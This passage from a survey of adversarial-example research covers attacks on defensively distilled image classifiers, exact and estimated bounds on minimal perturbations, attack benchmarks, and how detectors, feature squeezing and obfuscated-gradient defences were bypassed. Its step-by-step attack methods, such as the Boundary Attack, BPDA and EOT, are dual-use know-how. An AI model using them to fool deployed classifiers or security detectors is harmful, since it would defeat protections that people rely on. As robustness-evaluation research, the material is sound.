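Here h is a small number. Estimating the slope for each value in an image takes two queries. Inception v3 takes images with 268,203 values, so one full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore updates only a few values at a time, searches over a smaller version of the perturbation, and starts with the values that matter most. Chen and colleagues report that ZOO was about as effective as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

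Replacing gradients with probabilities does not get around distillation by itself. With a logit gap of 800, the target's probability rounds to zero at both neighbouring images, so its estimated slope is zero too. In exact arithmetic, logarithms would recover the gap between the logits, because

log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

but they cannot do so once the computer has rounded a probability to zero.

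*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the ZOO attack as not designed for distilled networks, and presents its own attack as the first attempt on such networks with access only to the output probabilities. The attack uses the Carlini-Wagner loss with logarithms of probabilities in place of logits, but the loss began at infinity and then settled at a positive value, which means the attack failed.

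They made two changes, adding a small constant to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero and adding random noise to the image at every step. At T = 5, the success rate was about 20% without noise and over 85% with noise of standard deviation 0.4. They describe the noise as carrying the image past a rigid barrier around its class. A simpler explanation is that the noise moves the image to points where the network is less certain and its probabilities no longer round to zero.

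Liu and colleagues also tested whether examples made on a network distilled at one temperature fooled networks distilled at others. These are some of the success rates:

| Temperature of the network attacked | On the same network (%) | On the network at T = 5 (%) | On the network at T = 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 78.8 |
| 10 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| 20 | 55.5 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
| 70 | 42.2 | 37.7 | 35.5 |
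| 100 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 26.6 |

The success rate depends heavily on the network used to make the examples and much less on the network being attacked. A direct attack on the network distilled at T = 100 succeeded in 26.6% of attempts, while examples made on the T = 5 network fooled it in 78.8%. The direct attack therefore failed mostly because its search missed adversarial examples that existed. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the mean L2 distance to an adversarial example did not increase with temperature.

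The individual percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Every rate in the full table is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests 90 attempts per cell, perhaps ten images with nine targets each. A rate of 26.6% from 90 attempts has a margin of error of about nine points, which could explain why the direct success rate at T = 100 is given as about 35% in the paper's text.

It is also doubtful that this was a black-box attack. Liu and colleagues concede that using a low-temperature network to attack a high-temperature one is not strictly black-box, since the attacker usually has no low-temperature version. They suggest that a company might offer both versions or have released the weaker one earlier. They also optimise with Adam, which needs gradients, but do not explain how the attacker gets gradients from probabilities, and they report no query counts. If their program differentiated the network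 itself, the direct attack used white-box information. The transfer results hold either way, because they depend only on how the second network labels the finished images.

The same paper includes a white-box attack that minimises the logit loss within a fixed L∞ budget. Its results bear on an open question about CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner had found a 77% increase in mean L∞ distance for random targets. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the attack reached every target for all 1,000 test images with a budget of 7 brightness steps. On the distilled networks, nearly all attempts succeeded with a budget of 10 steps, across a wide range of temperatures. The budget needed for the most resistant images therefore rose by roughly 40%. Although this measure differs from mean distance, it also suggests a modest gain in robustness.

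### Attacks that use only the label

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs neither probabilities nor a substitute. It begins far from the original image and works towards it:

1. Start from an image that already has a wrong label. For an untargeted attack, this can be random noise.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same.
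3. Take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original become negligibly small.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Close to a nearly flat boundary, about half of the random sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the attack shortens the steps.

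On undefended networks, the Boundary Attack's results were close to those of white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues measured the median squared change per pixel value. Converted to L2 distance, the Boundary Attack's figures are 1.68 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.31 and 0.15 for an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack.

They then ran it on distilled networks, trained with Carlini and Wagner's published code, and gave it nothing but the label. FGSM failed on both. The Boundary Attack produced these medians:

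| Dataset | Squared change per value, ordinary → distilled | Equivalent L2 distance | Increase in L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0036 → 0.0042 | 1.68 → 1.81 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000056 → 0.000013 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 52% |

Brendel and colleagues call the perturbations "fairly similar" with and without distillation, and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. That is accurate for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the squared change more than doubled, although the distance was still very small. A distance of 0.20, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by less than one brightness step.

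On CIFAR-10, the L2 distances that Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack found for the easiest targets were more than twice as large on the distilled network, possibly because very large logits made the search less efficient. Logit size cannot affect the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. Its distances also increased on CIFAR-10, though by less, which suggests that distillation did move the boundary outwards somewhat. However, each comparison involves only one ordinary and one distilled network.

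The Boundary Attack needs a very large number of queries because it uses so little information. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, it took an average of 1.2 million predictions per image to converge. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations, and DeepFool took 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. Brendel and colleagues give no counts for the distilled networks. They note that an attacker who only needs a change too small to see can stop much earlier.

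An attacker who trains a substitute model queries the target a few thousand times and can then attack any number of images without further queries, but the changes to each image must be large enough to transfer. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the target's output labels, needs separate queries for each image but finds much smaller changes. An evaluator with a copy of the model can easily make many queries, so the Boundary Attack gives a better estimate of how close adversarial examples are to the original images.

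### The revised defence

Papernot and McDaniel responded to these attacks in *Extending Defensive Distillation*. They conceded that the original defence was vulnerable to adversarial examples transferred from an undefended substitute and to optimisation attacks that get past gradient masking. Their revised version keeps the softmax temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the main cause of the masking, and adds an outlier class for inputs that should not be trusted.

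The first network trains on ordinary labels. It then processes each training image N times with dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units. If its logits vary greatly from one pass to the next, the network is uncertain about the image. With z̄ⱼ as the average logit for class j, the measure of uncertainty is

σ(x) = (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ − z̄ⱼ)²

where m numbers the passes. The second network trains on labels that divide the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

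outlier class: α · σ(x)/σ_max

correct class: 1 − α · σ(x)/σ_max

Here σ_max is the largest uncertainty found on any image, and α controls the weight given to the uncertainty. Papernot and McDaniel used α = 0.9 and N = 20. An image with half the maximum uncertainty gets 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for the correct one. Unlike the original soft labels, these labels assign no probability to the other real classes, so they carry no information about which digits resemble each other.

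The training loss also contains a term meant to protect against very small changes. As printed, this term is constant unless a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by more than 40, and beyond that point it rewards a larger gap. The formula probably contains a sign error, which makes it hard to know exactly what the program computed.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the defence on MNIST. Its accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it put fewer than 1% of unaltered images in the outlier class. They attacked it with a fast gradient method, JSMA and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's, which fooled the undefended network in 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of attempts respectively. They counted an attack on the defended network as a failure if the image kept its correct label or was assigned to the outlier class.

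The defended network handled a large fraction of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with L2 changes below 4. Changes larger than about 5 began to alter the digit a person would see. The optimisation attack was more successful, and it left what the paper calls an "evasion window" for κ between 2 and 2.5.

To check for gradient masking, they also transferred examples from substitutes with the same architecture and training data, some undefended and some with the revised defence. These black-box attacks fooled the network about as often as the white-box ones. FGSM had failed when applied directly to the original distilled networks but succeeded through a substitute. The similar rates are evidence against that kind of masking, but they would also appear if both sets of attacks were too weak.

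Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary. Their attacks took some account of the defence by excluding the outlier class as a target, but they report detection rates at chosen attack settings rather than the smallest successful change for each image. A stricter adaptive attack would require the target's logit to exceed all others, including the outlier's, and would search for the smallest change using many values of c and several starting points. Brendel and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wiyatno and Xu all attacked the original form of distillation, so their results do not show whether the revised version would withstand such an attack.

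## How close the attacks come to the true minimum

An attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, so researchers need another method to measure how far it overshoots. On very small networks, a solver can calculate the minimum exactly. On larger ones, researchers estimate a lower bound from the network's gradients or compare each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks.

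### Exact distances from a solver

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much the distortion found by Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST exceeds the true minimum. They used Reluplex, a program that proves statements about networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Given an image, a target label and a distance δ, Reluplex either finds an image within δ of the original that gets the target label or proves that none exists.

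They turned these yes-or-no answers into a distance by bracketing the minimum:

1. Run a Carlini-Wagner attack. The minimum lies between zero and the distance it finds.
2. Ask the solver whether an adversarial example exists within the midpoint of this range.
3. If the solver finds one, lower the top of the range. If it proves that there is none, raise the bottom to the midpoint.
4. Repeat until the two ends are less than 0.001 apart.

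If the attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.040 and the solver proves that none exists within 0.020, the minimum is between 0.020 and 0.040. If the solver then finds an example at 0.030, the upper bound drops to 0.030. Six solver queries are enough to reach the required precision.

The solver doesn't follow gradients, so its results remain correct even when a defence makes gradients vanish. Its proofs also cover every image within the distance being checked, including images that no attack would test.

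The network had three layers with 24 hidden units each and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of digits correctly. Carlini and colleagues took 10 test images and tried all nine wrong labels for each, which gave 90 searches for each network and distance. They used L∞ and L1, because Reluplex can express both with linear equations and ReLU units. They also tested a second network of the same design that had undergone adversarial training. Many searches ran out of time, and these are the results for those that finished:

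| Network and distance | Searches finished | Mean distance, Carlini-Wagner | Mean distance, true minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the improvement from each search, so it differs from the ratio of the two means. Carlini and colleagues set aside the second row because only six searches finished. In the other three rows, the attack came within about 6% to 12% of the minimum on average.

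The gap was much larger for some images, with the true minimum often 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. An image with a large gap for one target tended to have large gaps for others too. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the solver found adversarial examples 21% to 47% closer to the original than the attack did, depending on the target.

In the most extreme cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example, and the search settled in a local minimum. When the researchers moved the starting point slightly towards the solver's answer, the attack found that example. Random starting points did not help much, so although extra ones are still worthwhile, an evaluator cannot rely on them to reach the true minimum.

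The averages may also be unrepresentative because they leave out the unfinished searches. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, so it must have been about 0.078 for the unfinished ones. The 11.6% gap therefore comes from images with unusually close adversarial examples, and the gap for the other images is unknown.

### A defence that increased the true distance

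The L∞ search finished on both the undefended and the adversarially trained network for 35 image-target pairs. Adversarial training raised the mean minimal distance for these pairs from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also calls this a 423% improvement, but a factor of 4.2 is an increase of about 320%.) For seven of the pairs, the defence made the attack easier, reducing the minimal distance by 12.8% on average.

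This proof is stronger evidence than any offered for defensive distillation. No future attack can find examples for these pairs that are closer by more than the solver's tolerance of 0.001. But the proof covers only 10 images and a tiny network. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence which fails on a large dataset will probably fail on a small one too, so a small test can expose a bad defence. A good result on a small network still may not hold for larger ones.

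The Carlini-Wagner attack would have led to almost the same conclusion. Its mean distance on the 35 pairs rose by a factor of 4.3, from 0.042 to 0.18. The attack overestimated both distances by a similar proportion, so the error nearly cancelled in the ratio.

The researchers did not test a distilled network, where the attack's error might differ. If an attack overestimated the minimum by 6% on one network and 12% on another, the measured distance would rise by almost 6% even if the true minimum were the same. An error of that size would matter for the small increases measured after distillation on MNIST. It could not explain the larger increases on CIFAR-10 unless the attack worked far worse on the distilled network.

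### Why verification does not reach large networks

Once each ReLU unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is just a set of linear equations, which a solver can solve quickly. Each unit can be in either state, so 72 units have 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, combinations. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows very rapidly in the worst case.

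The L1 distance makes the problem harder still. Reluplex has to write the absolute change to each pixel as

|δᵢ| = ReLU(2δᵢ) − δᵢ

which adds 784 ReLU units for an MNIST image. This may be why so few L1 searches finished. But the adversarially trained network had just as many units, and its searches finished far more often. The researchers checked whether fewer of its units changed state between the original and the adversarial image, found no significant difference, and left the puzzle open.

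In 2017, Carlini and colleagues reported that exact verification was limited to networks with at most a few hundred units. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still describes the method as slow and unsuitable for large networks, although it reports that later work made it more efficient.

Current programs can answer some questions within seconds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times for the Cora benchmark, where the two fastest programs took between six and seven seconds each on 16 consecutive questions. In all 16 cases they found a counterexample, which requires only one bad input, whereas a proof of robustness has to cover every input in the region.

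For large image classifiers, researchers still measure attacks against other attacks. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they used the smallest distance found by any attack in their pool as the reference. Exact minima would have been a better reference, but computing them was impractical for networks of this size.

### Estimating a lower bound from slopes

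Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a cheaper way to approach the minimum from below. Suppose the predicted class leads another by 5 logits, and this lead cannot shrink by more than 4 for each unit of distance anywhere near the image. The other class then cannot catch up within a distance of 5/4 = 1.25. In general, no adversarial example exists within

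min over j ≠ c of (z_c(x) − z_j(x)) / L_j

where c is the predicted class and L_j is the steepest rate at which its lead over class j changes anywhere within a radius R of the image. The guarantee extends no further than R.

With the correct value of L_j, this is a proof. Finding that value requires locating the steepest point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They draw batches of random images within the radius, calculate the gradient of the lead at each image, and keep the largest gradient from each batch. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the whole region. The resulting lower bound is the CLEVER score.

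CLEVER scores can be computed for ImageNet networks without running an attack. Weng and colleagues report that the scores agree with the distances found by strong attacks, and that distilled networks score higher than undefended ones.

A distilled network's larger logits cannot by themselves explain its better score, because they raise the lead and its slope in the same proportion. The better score is consistent with the results of attacks on distilled networks, which found adversarial examples at slightly greater distances. But if the random images miss a small region where the lead falls steeply, the estimated slope will be too low and the score too high. A better score could therefore also mean that steep regions were harder to sample.

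### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to develop FGSM, argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

"Ceil" rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, the function rounds each pixel to one of the brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which hardly changes the network's outputs or its adversarial examples. But the function is flat between jumps, so the gradient at a randomly sampled point is almost certainly zero. CLEVER then gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

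CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the theory allows. As the ramps narrow, the chance that a sample lands on one approaches zero, and the score is again far too high.

He also pointed out that computers round every number, which turns smooth functions into step functions. If units inside a network saturate, their gradients can round to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. A user who gets a good score therefore cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed, just as a low attack success rate can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack has failed.

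Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER takes its gradients at the logits, so it avoids the saturated softmax that masked the gradients in defensive distillation. It also samples many points around the image, which should help it avoid masking that is confined to a small area.

For staircases, they borrow a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The program applies the staircase when it calculates the network's output, but when it calculates the gradient, it treats the staircase as if it returned its input unchanged. This is reasonable because the staircase's output, h(x), is close to its input, x. They add that CLEVER is a white-box tool for designers, who know whether their network contains such a function.

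They tested the remedy on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other compressed the image as a JPEG. With BPDA, the average scores fell by 19% to 28%, depending on the transformation and the target, whereas a misleading method would have raised them.

The reply handles the staircase and the softmax only because the evaluator knows where the masking occurs. It doesn't provide a way to detect unnoticed masking. It also doesn't answer the main objection, because a maximum estimated from samples can still be too low.

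Even if CLEVER scores were true lower bounds, they would often leave a wide range of possible minimum distances. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average score for random targets was 0.049, while a Carlini-Wagner attack found examples at an average distance of 0.264, more than five times as far. On the ImageNet network, the two averages were 0.356 and 0.528. A second version of CLEVER, which also uses the curvature of the logits, gave a lower average score, 0.036, on the CIFAR-10 network.

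### Cheaper searches for the minimum

Other researchers tried to tighten the upper bound by making the search faster. The Carlini-Wagner attack spends much of its time searching for the constant c that balances distance against misclassification. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* reports that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so no single value suits every image.

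Its attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), has no such constant. It keeps the perturbation at a fixed length ε, changes its direction with the help of the gradient, and adjusts ε after each step. Let xₖ₋₁ be the current image and x the original. One untargeted step works as follows:

v = (xₖ₋₁ − x) + α · ∇loss / ‖∇loss‖₂

εₖ = (1 − γ) · εₖ₋₁ if xₖ₋₁ already has a wrong label, and (1 + γ) · εₖ₋₁ if it does not

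xₖ = x + εₖ · v / ‖v‖₂

The first line moves the perturbation a distance α in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss on the correct label. The second line sets a smaller length after a success and a larger one after a failure. The third line rescales the perturbation to that length, and the program then clips any pixel value outside the valid range. The attack returns the closest adversarial example it has found.

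With γ = 0.05 and a perturbation of length 1, a failure raises the length to 1.05 and a success then lowers it to 0.9975. An attack that keeps crossing the boundary therefore shortens the perturbation by 0.25% every two steps, making a fine search for the boundary.

DDN came close to the Carlini-Wagner distances in as few as 100 steps. For untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, it found smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack and took less than 10 minutes, compared with over 35 hours.

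Dividing the gradient by its length lets even a very small gradient produce a full step. This does not help when the gradient is exactly zero, as it often is on a distilled network, so an evaluator would still have to divide the logits by T or choose another loss.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, an attack for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Like DeepFool, FAB treats the nearby decision boundary as flat and moves the image to it. It also pulls each step towards the original image, and after crossing the boundary it moves part of the way back before continuing. Croce and Hein report that FAB matches or beats established attacks and finds good examples quickly.

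*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduced FMN, which adjusts the length of the perturbation much as DDN does but also covers L0, L1 and L∞. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes FMN as alternating between reducing the limit ε for as long as the image remains adversarial and searching for an adversarial example within that limit. In Pintor's tests, FMN found smaller perturbations in less time than existing L0, L1 and L∞ attacks, and did about as well as the best L2 attacks.

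### Ranking the attacks

The attack's own inventors ran each of these comparisons and chose the networks, settings and amount of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted, under common rules. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some undefended and others with various defences. Each attack could make at most 2,000 queries per image, with every prediction and every gradient calculation counted as one query.

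For attacks that need a fixed budget, the benchmark searched for the smallest budget that worked. It also kept the closest adversarial example each attack found at any point, because many programs return only the last one.

The benchmark combines all the attacks into a reference by taking the smallest distance any of them found for each image. An attack's optimality on one network is then

(ρ·ε₀ − area) / (ρ·ε₀ − reference area)

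Here ρ is the clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference succeeds on every image. Each area is measured under a curve of robust accuracy against budget, from 0 to ε₀. The score is 100% if the attack matches the reference on every image. Cinà and colleagues rank attacks by their average score over the networks.

In the earlier example of attacks A and B on ten images, A found the smallest change for every image, so it is also the reference, and ε₀ is 2.5. Each area equals the attack's mean distance with failures counted as 2.5, which is 0.90 for A and 1.68 for B. B's optimality is therefore (2.5 − 1.68) / (2.5 − 0.90), or 51%.

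An attack whose distances were all 10% longer than A's would score 96%, so a score in the high nineties doesn't mean that the distances are within a few percent of the reference. The reference itself may be longer than the true minimum, because masked gradients could cause every attack in the pool to miss it.

On CIFAR-10, the leading attacks were σ-zero for L0 (98.4%), PDPGD for L1 (93.2%), DDN and APGD for L2 (both 92.9%), and a targeted form of APGD for L∞ (97.6%). APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, was designed for fixed budgets. The same attacks led on ImageNet, except that APGD was slightly ahead of PDPGD for L1. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, as DDN does, and none uses a fixed step size.

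### One attack, many programs

Different implementations of the same attack gave very different results. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD implementation scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART starts each attack from five random points by default, and these restarts used up the allowed queries before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets.

On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% for L2, compared with 36.2% for the original implementation. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits. Eight years earlier, the same choice of loss had determined whether attacks worked on distilled networks.

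The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack varied as well. These are its optimality scores in five libraries on the five CIFAR-10 networks, beside the best score of any L2 attack:

| Network | Best attack (%) | AdvLib (%) | Foolbox (%) | CleverHans (%) | ART (%) | TorchAttacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 65.3 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
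| Adversarially trained | 98.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 44.8 |
| Gradient-obscuring defence | 95.8 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| Adversarially trained, more data | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 84.4 |

The attack's average score across the five networks ranges from 65% in TorchAttacks to 82% in AdvLib, compared with 93% for DDN. So the attack is still close to the best on an undefended network, but falls well behind on some defended ones. Its L∞ version was among the five worst L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, averaging 62.5%.

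The query limit puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its long search to fit 2,000 queries. The ranking shows which attack gets closest to the true minimum with that modest number of queries, and a full-length Carlini-Wagner run might get closer.

A shortened or inefficient attack program can still make a weak defence look strong. The network with the gradient-obscuring defence mislabelled 36.9% of the images after ART's Carlini-Wagner attack and 99.3% after Foolbox's. It mislabelled about 34.5% before any attack, judging by the result of a faulty program that made one prediction per image and calculated no gradients. ART's version therefore fooled the network on only about 2% of the images, although it could make changes of any size.

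FAB failed on the same network in a less obvious way. Its L2 versions in AdvLib and from its inventors made the network misclassify 94% to 98% of the images, but their optimality was below 2%, compared with about 97% on the undefended network. Almost all of their adversarial examples were much further from the original images than necessary. The success rate with no limit on distance doesn't reveal this problem, and an evaluator who looked only at the distances could mistake it for robustness.

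Since no single attack performs best in every case, Scionis and colleagues combine several. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the average optimality most per query. They chose the combinations using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations scored at least 98% on every test network for all four distances.

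DDN was in their L2 pool but not in any of the combinations, and they left the Carlini-Wagner attack and FAB out of the pool entirely. Their L2 combinations used PDGD, ALMA and a form of APGD that they had adapted to search for minimal perturbations. The high scores show that a few attacks can nearly reproduce the results of the whole pool, but the scores cannot reveal an adversarial example that the whole pool missed.

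## The same failure in later defences, and tests for it

Researchers proposed many defences after 2016 and often reported low attack success rates again. Between 2017 and 2020, four large re-evaluations tested defences from dozens of papers. Most proved weaker than first reported. Several had hidden gradients, and others had been tested only against attacks that stopped too early, used a poor loss or ignored part of the defence.

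### Ten detectors

By 2017 some researchers had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on this approach. They used their targeted L2 attack and considered three attackers: one who did not know that a detector existed, one who had full access to it, and one who knew how it worked but had to train a copy.

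Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than reported even against an attacker who did not know about them. One of the six, a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples. It also rejected 28% of unaltered images.

The attacker with full access defeated all ten. If a detector gives each image a score D(x), positive for suspicious images, the attacker can add it to the classifier as one more class with the logit

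(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ zⱼ(x)

With a largest ordinary logit of 10, a score of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so the combined network labels the image "adversarial". A score of −0.2 gives 8, and the ordinary label wins. The attacker then runs the usual attack on the combined network, and any success fools the classifier and the detector together. These are the mean L2 distances for some of the detectors:

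| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading the inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of outputs in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement between runs with dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The density detector compares an image's hidden-layer outputs with those of training images in the same class. On MNIST, it nearly doubled the distance between adversarial examples and the original images. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical of their new class than the original images were of theirs. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the pixels at the edge of a digit image are almost always black and attacks tend to brighten them.

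The dropout detector runs the classifier many times with dropout and rejects images on which the runs disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it added this disagreement as an extra class, and it rarely succeeded because the loss was poor. The detector computes disagreement from probabilities, so no constant c suited the whole search, as with the probability-based penalties in their 2016 tests. When they instead summed the logit losses of several networks, each with a fixed random choice of units, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

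### Feature squeezing

Unlike distillation, feature squeezing did stop ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples. It makes simplified copies of an image by reducing the number of brightness levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The classifier then runs on the original and the copies, and the detector rejects the image if the predicted probabilities differ too much. Its developers reported that, against an attacker who did not adapt to it, one version was 98.80% accurate at detecting Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 87.50% accurate on CIFAR-10.

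The attack succeeded on the ordinary classifier, so masked gradients cannot explain these results. A more likely reason is that a minimal change puts the image only just across the decision boundary, so simplifying the image easily moves it back. Carlini and Wagner found the same effect with a detector that blurs images. Blurring restored the correct label for 80% of their low-confidence examples, but it did not increase the distance required once they included the blur in the network under attack.

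He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, likewise adapted their attack to both kinds of squeezing. They treated the median filter as an extra layer of the classifier. Rounding to fewer brightness levels has no useful gradient, so for that method they rounded the image after every step of the search and checked whether the rounded image still fooled the classifier. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original.

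Median filters gave no protection. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on every image despite a 3-by-3 filter, and the mean L2 distance was 1.29, compared with 1.38 without the filter. Reducing the number of brightness levels helped more. With only black and white left, the attack still succeeded on every MNIST image, but the mean distance rose to 3.86. On CIFAR-10, with eight levels per colour, it rose from 0.214 to 0.945.

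He and colleagues describe these changes as small, and on CIFAR-10 a distance of 0.945 is about four brightness steps per value if spread evenly. But the distance grew by a factor of 2.8 on MNIST and 4.4 on CIFAR-10, more than it did with distillation on either dataset. Some of this increase may come from the search, which had no gradient for the effect of rounding on the image. The detector that combined both kinds of squeezing was not much stronger than reducing brightness levels alone.

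*Feature Squeezing* reports lower success rates from the developers' own adaptive test. The defence chose the threshold between black and white at random for each digit, and the attacker tried to fool three thresholds at once. The attacker succeeded in 46.5% of untargeted attempts, and in 34.5% and 28.5% of attempts for two choices of target. Many of the altered digits were unrecognisable or looked suspicious. Random thresholds may therefore make the attack harder, but the test doesn't rule out that a better search would succeed more often.

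An attacker may not need to model the squeezing. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) showed that existing attacks with stronger settings got past the combined detector on both datasets, with little visible distortion. Examples further past the decision boundary are harder for squeezing to move back, and they also transfer better to other models.

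### Three types of obfuscated gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design rather than being learned by the network during training.

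Defensive distillation fits better with learned masking, because training produces the large logits that hide its gradients. The distinction is not sharp, because the defender chooses the temperature and Athalye and colleagues count numerical instability as one cause of obfuscation. They divide obfuscated gradients into three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step that has no derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change to a pixel usually does not change the code. Its developers attacked it with a method designed for such codes and reported a robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Adding adversarial training raised this to 80%.

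Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, computing the gradient through a smooth substitute for the encoding. For level k of l, the substitute is

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Rounding these values up gives the original code. (The paper's formula rounds down, which would turn almost all of them into zeros.) This attack reduced the robust accuracy of models using the encoding to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding made the adversarially trained model less robust.

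Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence enlarges each ImageNet picture to a random size and places it at a random position on a black background. A gradient computed for one size and position may be useless for another. The defence's developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of sizes and positions. They considered an attack on all of them computationally impossible.

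There are about 12,500 combinations, but an attacker can estimate the average gradient from a sample of them. This technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation and E is the average over all such transformations. With EOT, the attack reached its target for every image and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though an attack on an image counted as a success only if the network mislabelled the image ten times out of ten.

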